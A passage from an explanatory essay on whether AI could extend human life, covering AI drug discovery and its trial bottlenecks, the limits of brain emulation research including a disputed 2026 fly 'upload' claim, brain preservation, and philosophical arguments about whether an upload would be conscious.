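Four months later he sounded much more certain. In a video for investors released on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", Financial Express reports. Anthropic was about to sell 825 million shares on the stock market at an expected $70 to $78 each. Its prospectus stated only that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach.

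Amodei and Hassabis both gain if customers and investors believe these forecasts. BioCentury (2026) counts Anthropic as the fifth technology giant to release an AI platform for the life sciences in one quarter, after Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Anthropic also runs its own biology laboratory, and Hassabis heads both DeepMind and a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Amodei also has a personal reason to care. His father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs arrived that cure about 95 percent of patients, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

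Drug companies are much less optimistic. According to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*, Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which helped to develop that first CRISPR medicine, used the phrase "complete BS" when recalling a conversation with an unnamed technology leader who had told him that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years. News reports printed the phrase as a reply to Amodei's video. NDTV Profit reports Leiden's evidence that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies across 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug.

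That is good evidence about the tools Vertex tried, but it doesn't refute the 2024 essay, which is about a much more capable AI that nobody had built when Vertex ran its tests. The evidence does count against the November claim, because that claim has a deadline. Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years, so a cure that reaches patients by 2036 should already be in development unless something shortens the process.

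Even if the November claim came true, life expectancy would rise only to about 90, by Olshansky's estimate. Reaching 150 would require AI to help treat aging itself.

### What AI has produced so far

The result closest to aging research came in August 2025 from OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested $180 million. OpenAI trained a small language model on protein data, and the two companies used it to redesign SOX2 and KLF4, two of the Yamanaka factors that can reset an adult cell. Retro's scientists then tested the new proteins on human cells in laboratory dishes.

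More than 30 percent of the model's versions of SOX2 worked better than the natural protein, although on average they differed from it in more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. Cells given the best redesigned proteins produced over 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells given the natural ones. The treated cells also showed signs of repairing damaged DNA better.

The model was useful, because a person could hardly have found these proteins by changing one amino acid at a time. But the markers measure how strongly a cell is turning into a stem cell, and doctors treating a living person need to stop that change before it is complete. A more powerful factor could make it harder to stop in time. The experiment did not test whether any animal became healthier or lived longer.

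Insilico Medicine has tested an AI-designed drug, rentosertib, in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. The company's AI identified a protein to block, called TNIK, and then designed a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, and a first safety trial in 78 healthy people followed.

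Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then tested the drug in a 12-week trial of 71 patients, reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72 to 83 percent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

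The trial became famous for a secondary result. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the 17 patients on placebo, it fell by 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres, so chance could still explain it. Xu and colleagues call for larger and longer trials. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a second trial, in 60 American patients, but it is also planned to last only 12 weeks.

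By mid-2026, few AI-discovered drugs had reached trials, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Those that had tended to do better than other drugs in phase 1, the first round of testing in people. That advantage might not last, because phase 1 mostly tests safety and dosage rather than whether a drug works. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it didn't get past an early trial. Generate:Biomedicines is starting two phase 3 trials, the large final kind, of an asthma treatment. Axios quotes an HSBC banker who expects regulators to approve the first AI-enabled drug in two or three years.

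AI has made a clearer difference earlier in the process. Novartis researchers working on Huntington's disease used AI to design 15 million possible compounds and made only about 60 of them in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026). Anthropic says its model Claude helped at every step in working out the first 3D structure of a vault particle, a large hollow protein shell, from a prokaryotic cell, and that another of its models designed small proteins to attach to scorpion nerve toxins. Fortune (February 2026) described AI agents at the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that handle analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch a project into years. Amodei's virtual biologist would do this kind of work, but people still run the laboratories.

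### Why faster discovery would not make medicine much faster

Noam Solomon, who heads the biotechnology company Immunai, told Calcalist that discovery is the "lighter" problem and that the harder one is getting drugs to succeed in trials. Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the idea in 1967 to explain why adding processors does not speed up a program indefinitely. If a fraction *f* of a job goes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

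*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. Discovery takes a third of the time, so *f* = 1/3. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the overall speedup is *S* = 1 / (2/3 + 1/30), or about 1.43, and the programme takes 8.4 years.

| What AI speeds up | Length of programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
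| Nothing | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery, from 4 years to Insilico's 18 months | 9.5 years | 1.3 |
| Discovery, 10 times | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| Discovery, so that it takes no time at all | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Discovery 10 times, trials and approval twice | 4.4 years | 2.7 |
| Everything, 10 times | 1.2 years | 10 |

Discovering new treatments instantly would save four years, and AI could save more only by changing the trials. If each new treatment had to wait for the previous one, reaching longevity escape velocity would require developing treatments about 4.5 times faster. Even with instant discovery, companies would then have to finish trials and win approval in under three years instead of eight.

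Amodei has a good partial answer to this. The Amdahl's law estimate is for one drug, but drug companies could test hundreds at once. Patients would wait eight years for the first treatments and then get new ones at whatever rate AI had discovered them. This works less well the more each new treatment builds on the results of earlier ones. De Grey's plan would suit parallel work because it repairs several kinds of damage separately. But researchers would still have to test the treatments in combination, since a patient who needs seven repairs needs them to be safe together.

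AI could also help by choosing better drugs. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If AI raised that to one in two, trials using the same hospitals and volunteers could produce about five times as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. This may matter more than faster discovery, but the evidence for higher success rates so far comes mostly from phase 1 trials.

Amodei also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need many patients to distinguish its effect from chance. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines within nine months partly because the vaccines worked so well, and partly because the virus was infecting millions of people, so researchers quickly saw enough cases to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Researchers testing an aging treatment can't get results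 that quickly, because they have to wait for people to grow old.

### How long it takes to show that people live longer

The most direct test of a treatment for aging is to give it to half of a group of volunteers and count the deaths. The length of such a trial depends on how many deaths the researchers need. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect needs about

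*D* = 31.4 / (ln *R*)²

deaths, where *R* is the hazard among treated people divided by the hazard among untreated people. A drug that cuts the hazard by 20 percent has an *R* of 0.8, so the trial needs about 631 deaths. One that halves the hazard needs only 66. With 5,000 volunteers who die at the rates in the simple Gompertz model, the wait would be:

| Age of volunteers at the start | Drug that cuts the hazard by 20% | Drug that halves the hazard |
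|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 years | 7.5 years |
| 50 | 17 years | 4 years |
| 60 | 10 years | 1.7 years |
| 70 | 5 years | 9 months |

The right-hand column supports Amodei, because researchers could demonstrate a very large treatment effect in old people within a year. The left-hand column shows why a trial of a weaker drug in middle-aged people takes decades, but middle age is when a drug that only slows aging would do the most good. Real trials would take longer than the table suggests, because volunteers are usually healthier than average and some drop out.

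The table also assumes that the drug works fully from the first day, but the benefit of a drug that slows aging would build gradually. Suppose the risk of death doubled every sixteen years in people who took the drug, instead of every eight. After a year, their risk would be only about 4 percent lower than everyone else's. In this model, a trial with 5,000 volunteers would take nearly eight years if they were 70 at the start and about fifteen if they were 40.

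Larger trials could save some of that time. Enrolling 50,000 volunteers aged 40 would shorten the trial of the weaker drug from 25 years to a little over six, and the trial of the drug that slows aging from fifteen years to about eight. Governments could pay for such trials and make them easier to join. But no reform would let researchers see someone live to 150 any time soon, because a volunteer who is 60 in 2026 wouldn't turn 150 until 2116.

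### Could researchers stop waiting for deaths?

Researchers could finish trials of aging treatments much sooner with a validated biomarker of aging, a measurement that changes within months and reliably shows whether a treatment will lengthen life. Doctors already use blood pressure this way. They prescribe drugs that lower it without waiting to see whether each patient has a stroke, because earlier trials showed that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes.

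The best-known candidate measures of aging are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Even if a clock predicts who will die, a treatment that lowers its reading may not extend life. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. Doctors have wrongly assumed before that treating a warning sign would save lives. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that more people died on the drugs than on placebo.

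A biomarker of aging would need the same kind of proof. Researchers would have to run at least a few trials long enough to count deaths, then check whether the treatments that improved the biomarker were also the ones that saved lives. Enrolling old volunteers would make this faster. AI could help find the best combination of measurements, but researchers would still need the data on deaths from these trials.

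Reprogramming is especially hard to evaluate with epigenetic clocks because it changes the marks they measure. A treated cell might look decades younger on the clock even if the patient gained nothing. A clock validated for rapamycin would therefore need new evidence before anyone could trust it for reprogramming.

A biomarker that passed these tests could greatly shorten drug development. Suppose it let companies complete trials and approval in three years instead of eight, while AI made discovery ten times as fast. A 12-year programme would then take 3.4 years. That is three and a half times as fast as today, and close to the speed required for escape velocity even if every treatment has to wait for the previous one.

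Amodei hopes AI will build better animal and cell models, or computer simulations, that predict what a drug will do in people. He thinks this is especially important for aging because aging unfolds over decades. In principle, a good enough simulation could simulate forty years of a patient's life in an afternoon.

Biologists are a long way from such a simulation. Nobody has modelled the full complexity of a cell, let alone an organ or a whole body. In an essay discussed by Dattani and Trefethen, the biologist Claus Wilke recalls papers from the 2000s that made one protein-design problem after another look solved. Twenty years later, researchers were still working on all of them. Wilke thinks AI has done best on problems where success was always most likely and data were plentiful, such as those involving proteins that dissolve in water.

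David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, expects progress from many models, each trained on one narrow kind of prediction. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that most language models handle the nuances of biology poorly, and he compared people's current grasp of its language to a toddler's. A simulation of aging would also need to be checked against people who had taken the treatments for many years, and no one has yet. Until then, the best use of a simulation would be to choose which drugs to test.

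A superintelligence could improve nearly everything in these calculations by finding treatments with larger effects, designing better measurements and learning more from each experiment. But it would still need facts about the human body that nobody has recorded, and some of those take time to appear. If a treatment causes a cancer that takes twenty years to grow, even a trial with a million volunteers could miss the danger for many years.

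People don't have to wait for proof, however. Some already take rapamycin without proof that it slows human aging, and many more might take a treatment that made old animals visibly younger. Treatments that reverse aging are likely to be the most useful to the old and also the easiest to test, because a strong effect would show within months. An 85-year-old might sensibly accept an unknown risk of cancer at 105 in return for a good chance of living that long. A healthy 40-year-old has more to lose and can wait longer for better evidence.

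## How a brain could be scanned, modelled and run on a computer

Uploading would get around aging without curing it. Technicians would scan an old brain, build a computer model from the scan and run the model. A model that succeeds is called a whole brain emulation. Nobody has made one of any animal yet, not even of a worm with about 300 neurons.

A model of a brain would need to reproduce the internal causes of the original's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls such a model an emulation, and calls a model that matches only the output a simulation. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the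 memory or report that it had none.

Emulating a person would take three stages. Researchers would first record the activity of living brains and map the structure of a dead one. They would then turn the map into a working model by giving each neuron rules for responding to its inputs. Finally, they would run the model with a physical or simulated body, which would give it sensory input and something to move.

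### How much detail and computing power a model would need

Neuroscientists don't know how much of the brain's biology a model has to include. In 2008 the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that listed possible levels of detail. For each level they estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to run a human brain at normal speed. Four of their levels were:

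| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires and how it affects the neurons it connects to | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | Electric currents in each part of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolism | Currents, plus the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

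Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected one of the first three levels to be enough. The largest supercomputers now perform about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second, so they are already fast enough for the first level. The second would take about ten thousand such machines.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need about the same, 86 billion of them would take up to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. A leading AI chip of 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so 4,500 to 9,000 chips could store the whole model. AI companies already run larger clusters, but getting so many chips to exchange signals quickly enough is harder than storing the model.

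Lu and colleagues have run 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. But they estimated the wiring from MRI and other scans that can't show individual neurons, so their model was the size of a human brain but not a copy of one. Simple models are now limited mainly by a lack of data, rather than by computing power.

### Recording living brains and mapping dead ones

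Most large recordings of brain activity use calcium imaging. Scientists alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae, which are transparent, and about half of the neurons in the worm. Most recordings capture only 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to catch every signal.

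In mice, researchers have filmed about a million neurons at once, or little more than 1 percent of the brain's neurons. Light scatters so much in brain tissue that they can't see single neurons deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. In people, doctors have to insert electrodes to record single neurons, and one modern probe picks up about 100 at most. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers will never be able to record every neuron in a human brain individually.

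Mapping structure is easier because a dead brain doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they like. They soak it in chemicals that hold everything in place, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain but produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

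Anyone emulating a person would therefore have to work out how the neurons behave mostly from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning rules for this in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger brains. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from a fly would work for a person.

### Why the worm has resisted emulation since 1986

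The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system in 1986, after about fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases chemicals that affect another. An ordinary laptop can run a simple model of that many neurons, but forty years after the map was published, no model reproduces everything the worm does.

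The main reason is that a connectome shows where signals can go but not what effect they have. Electron microscopes reveal the shapes of neurons but very little about their molecules, so the map doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts, and often doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. The map can also miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and it leaves out how synapses change as the animal learns.

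Some signals don't follow the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can affect cells some distance away. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons were also communicating outside their synapses.

Worms also differ in their wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model that combines one worm's map with another's recordings may therefore match neither animal.

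Researchers also long lacked the tools to fill in what the map left out. They could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and a crawling worm bends so much that software struggles to track individual neurons. With so many values unknown, different sets of guesses can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't show that the guesses are right.

Recent models do better. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues released BAAIWorm, which has 136 of the worm's neurons and a simulated body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But they checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings, chose synapse properties to reproduce known activity, and modelled only this behaviour.

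Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the predictions kept improving with more data at the same rate, reaching two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### What models of fish, flies and mice have predicted

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons. By 2025, researchers had photographed whole larval brains but were still correcting the first complete connectome. Vishwanathan and colleagues had mapped a region that helps control the eyes, with about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses. Their simple model, based on the wiring of one fish, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 fish.

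Liu and colleagues modelled the circuit that a larva uses to hold its position when its surroundings seem to move. They ran the model in a simulated fish and then in a robot, and both stayed in place in moving water using only vision. They built the model from recordings of activity, without a connectome, and each unit stood for a group of neurons.

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring alone can reveal a lot. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of about 127,400 neurons. Each neuron in the model has a voltage *V* that follows a standard equation:

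*τ* · d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*<sub>0</sub>) + *I*

Input from other neurons, *I*, pushes the voltage up or down. Without input, it drifts back to its resting level *V*<sub>0</sub> at a speed set by *τ*. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, affects the neurons it connects to, and resets. The strength of a connection from one neuron to another is

*w* = *s* · *n* · *W*,

where *n* is the number of synapses between them in the connectome, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and *W* is a constant that is the same for the whole brain.

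Shiu and colleagues had to adjust only *W*, which they set so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and what would happen if particular neurons were switched on or off. They compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 percent were correct.

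The researchers had only one number to adjust, so they could hardly have tuned the model to give the right answers. Most of the information must have come from the connectome and from what biologists already knew about fly neurons. But feeding and grooming are among the simpler things a fly does. The model also cannot learn, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active.

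In 2025 the MICrONS consortium described the largest map of this kind from a mammal, covering a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. Before mapping it, researchers recorded some 75,000 neurons over nearly 20 hours while the mouse watched videos. Researchers need to connect recordings to wiring in this way to learn how structure determines activity.

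Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The model could predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos, and its artificial neurons came to respond most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones. It is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because it learned from the neurons' activity and not their wiring.

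An earlier model shows that matching one kind of brain recording doesn't guarantee matching another. Billeh and colleagues (2020) built a detailed model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and adjusted it to match recorded firing rates. Other researchers later found that the electric currents in the model didn't match those in real mice. To make them match, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

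### Did a company upload a fly in 2026?

In early March 2026 the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding next to an image of its flickering brain. A couple of days later its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model included more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

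The published work doesn't support the claim. As the essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains, Eon connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body. The brain model ran in 15-millisecond steps. After each step, Eon's software read the activity of a few neurons hand-picked by the company and translated it into commands such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".

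Pretrained controllers in the simulated body then computed the leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A short program that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced nearly the same video.

Eon acknowledged many of these limits in a blog post. It called the brain's visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative", and warned against treating the work as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon, said that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

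In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and training the networks between them until the body walked. Worms have no legs, so realistic walking doesn't show that a model contains a fly's brain.

Peer reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. The University of Washington team hadn't checked whether a random network would work as well as the worm's. Worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have contributed something useful to the walking. The team couldn't test Eon's system because Eon had released no paper or code.

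Scrambling the wiring, as the reviewers suggested, would be a good test of future claims. If a virtual fly behaves just as well with a scrambled connectome, the connectome isn't controlling its behaviour. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on criteria for success before anyone else announces an upload.

### From a fly to a person in neurons, data and money

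A complete map of a human brain would be far larger than any brain map researchers have produced. The table assumes images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and a cost of $100 per neuron, roughly the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give for recent work on zebrafish.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Image data | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 | 160 terabytes | $10 million |
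| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 80 terabytes | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 450 | 1 million terabytes | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | $8.6 trillion |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but scanning it would produce about 30 million times as much data. This is because the amount of data depends on volume, and human brain tissue is much less densely packed with neurons. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the human total to roughly 20 million terabytes.

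The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, so the cost has fallen 165-fold in about forty years, halving roughly every five years. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron. At the same pace, that would take about 70 more years.

AI could make this happen sooner, and has already greatly reduced the human work involved. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took an average of more than 11 hours of human work. By 2021, with AI doing most of the tracing, people needed about 19 minutes to check each one. Mammalian neurons are harder to reconstruct because they are larger and more complicated. For a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex published in 2024, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million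 person-years.

A newer AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly lets people check material 84 times faster. Checking accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost of mapping mouse brains. If that 95 percent became 84 times cheaper, the total cost would fall about 16-fold, and most of what remained would go to preparing and photographing the tissue. The remaining cost would still be enormous for a human brain. Photographing one in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

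Other methods might avoid some of this work. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, which makes its details large enough to see with a light microscope. They can also label particular proteins, which would supply some of the molecular information that electron microscopes miss. The research organisation E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, like barcodes, so that software can recognise which pieces belong to the same neuron. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

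AI also helps with the second stage, turning a map into a model. Lappalainen and colleagues started with a partial wiring map of the fly's visual system and had a computer adjust the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The model's neurons then responded to light and movement in many of the same ways as real ones, although the researchers had not trained the model on recordings of real neurons. This worked because biologists knew what that part of the brain does. It would be much harder to choose a training task for the parts of a person's brain that hold their memories.

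### Preserving brains until the technology exists

Most people alive today will probably die before anyone can upload them, so those who hope for it would need to have their brains preserved. Cryonics is one option, but the antifreeze chemicals that limit ice damage can dehydrate and shrink the brain, which makes it hard to check whether the connections between neurons have survived.

Another method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, begins much like brain mapping. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place, then add antifreeze and cool the brain until it becomes glassy. In 2018 Hayworth's foundation awarded a prize to a team that had used the method on a pig's brain, after electron microscope images showed that its synapses were well preserved. Fixation kills the cells, so doctors almost certainly could not revive the brain. That matters less for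 uploading, because scanning would destroy the brain anyway.

A preserved brain has no electrical activity, but long-term memories seem to survive without it. For some operations, surgeons cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients usually wake with their memories intact. The memories must therefore depend on something more lasting, such as the pattern and strength of synapses.

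In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on connections between neurons and the strength of synapses. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that someone could, in principle, recover memories from a fixed snapshot of a brain's structure, and a similar chance that a preserved brain could be emulated.

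These are opinions, and respondents differed widely. Nobody has read a specific memory from a preserved brain. The survey was also about well-preserved brains, but many people die far from anyone who could preserve their brain well. Brain tissue starts to deteriorate soon after the heart stops, and damaged blood vessels can keep the preservative chemicals from reaching parts of the brain.

### Why AGI will probably come before uploads

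The same neuroscientists gave median dates of about 2045 for emulating the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The AGI forecasts of 2032 (Metaculus) and 2050 (experts) are both much earlier than the date for a human. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, also expect AI to advance faster than emulation, and think detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, "if ever".

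AI developers have an easier task in one important respect, because they can use any design that works and test it in software. Someone emulating a brain has to copy a particular design from measurements that are slow, expensive and sometimes impossible.

AGI could speed up work on emulation. The work would still require microscopes and experiments on living animals, but results wouldn't take decades, as they do when researchers test whether a drug makes people live longer. Advanced AI might therefore help uploading more than it helps medicine for aging, even though uploading is much further away now.

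Some people have hoped that emulations would come before other kinds of AI because they might be safer. An emulated person would start with human values, and people could choose whom to scan. Zanichelli and colleagues mention easier alignment as one reason people give for pursuing brain-like AI. But a copied person would not automatically be safe, because someone who could run thousands of copies of themselves at high speed might gain enormous power, and their values could change over time.

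The main objection, which Bostrom discusses in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that emulation research could speed up the AI it is supposed to replace. Scientists would probably learn how useful parts of the brain work before they could copy a whole one. AI companies could then build those parts into systems with human-like abilities but without any particular person's values. Research on the fly's visual system shows that useful models of parts of a brain can come long before an emulation of the whole. AI companies have so far made rapid progress without connectomes, so this risk may be small. But that progress also makes it unlikely that emulations will arrive first unless governments hold back other AI for decades.

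Bradley and Saad imagine that happening in a story where AI causes several disasters in the 2030s, governments ban more advanced systems, and by 2080 a company is ready to emulate a human brain. The company builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people. Before she can think clearly, she goes through a long period resembling dreams or psychosis while engineers correct errors. The company secretly places her in virtual situations to test whether she is safe.

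If emulations can suffer, much of this would be cruel. Confining Emma, watching her and changing her goals might protect everyone else, but people would consider it deeply wrong to treat a human that way. Bradley and Saad argue that developers should delay creating such minds until they know how to make them safe without mistreating them.

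## Whether an upload would be conscious and the same person

Mistreating Emma would be cruel only if she could feel it. Someone who pays to be uploaded also has reason to ask whether the upload would feel anything, and whether it would be the same person. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers treats these questions separately. An upload might have no experiences, or it might have rich ones and still be someone else.

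A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A headache hurts, for example, and red looks a certain way. Philosophers call these felt qualities "qualia", and no instrument detects them. A complete physical description of a mouse might explain everything the mouse does without showing what being a mouse feels like, or whether it feels like anything. So even if engineers managed to build a perfect emulation of a brain, people could still doubt that it was conscious.

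### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, so they expect an accurate emulation to be conscious. A common objection is that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain need not be conscious. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another. Wetness depends on what the parts are, and the dispute is about whether consciousness does too.

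Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that it is like computing. He imagined surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the man has no experiences once his brain is entirely silicon.
2. Each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced, so he behaves the same way and says the same things throughout.
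3. His consciousness must therefore either vanish suddenly at one replacement or fade over many.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly. Swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would then switch a whole field of experience on and off, which would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature.
5. It is also unlikely to fade. Halfway through, the man would be watching a basketball game and praising the bright red uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he felt.
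6. The supposition is therefore probably false, and the man with the silicon brain is conscious.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Most of the dispute is about step 5. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realizes with horror that he is going blind while he hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could produce the horrified thought, because every remaining neuron is doing what it did before. Some brain-damaged patients deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, while the man at the basketball game reasons as well as ever.

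Other critics think the man could still be wrong about his experiences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection might miss a real change. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Chalmers can't assume the man's mind is working properly. If experience depends on neurons, then the processes the man uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning, even if they look normal from outside.

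In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) proposes an alternative to both sudden loss and fading. Suppose that the man's vivid experience of the game just is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. The pattern stays the same as chips replace his neurons, but it gradually becomes unclear whether what is in his skull still counts as a brain. Halfway through, there would be no fact about whether he was having the original vivid experience, and he would definitely not be having a duller one. By the end, he would definitely have no experiences. There would be no stage at which he was definitely both conscious and mistaken about his experience.

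This reply implies that there could be no fact about whether a person with a half-silicon brain is in pain, which many people will find harder to believe than that a chip could be conscious. But it shows that someone can reject Chalmers's conclusion without contradiction, which he never denied.

### Why the kind of computer might matter

Integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a different conclusion about uploads. It assigns each physical system a quantity called Φ (phi). *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that Φ measures how far the whole system influences its parts while each part keeps a distinct function. Only physical causes count, so what the software represents makes no difference.

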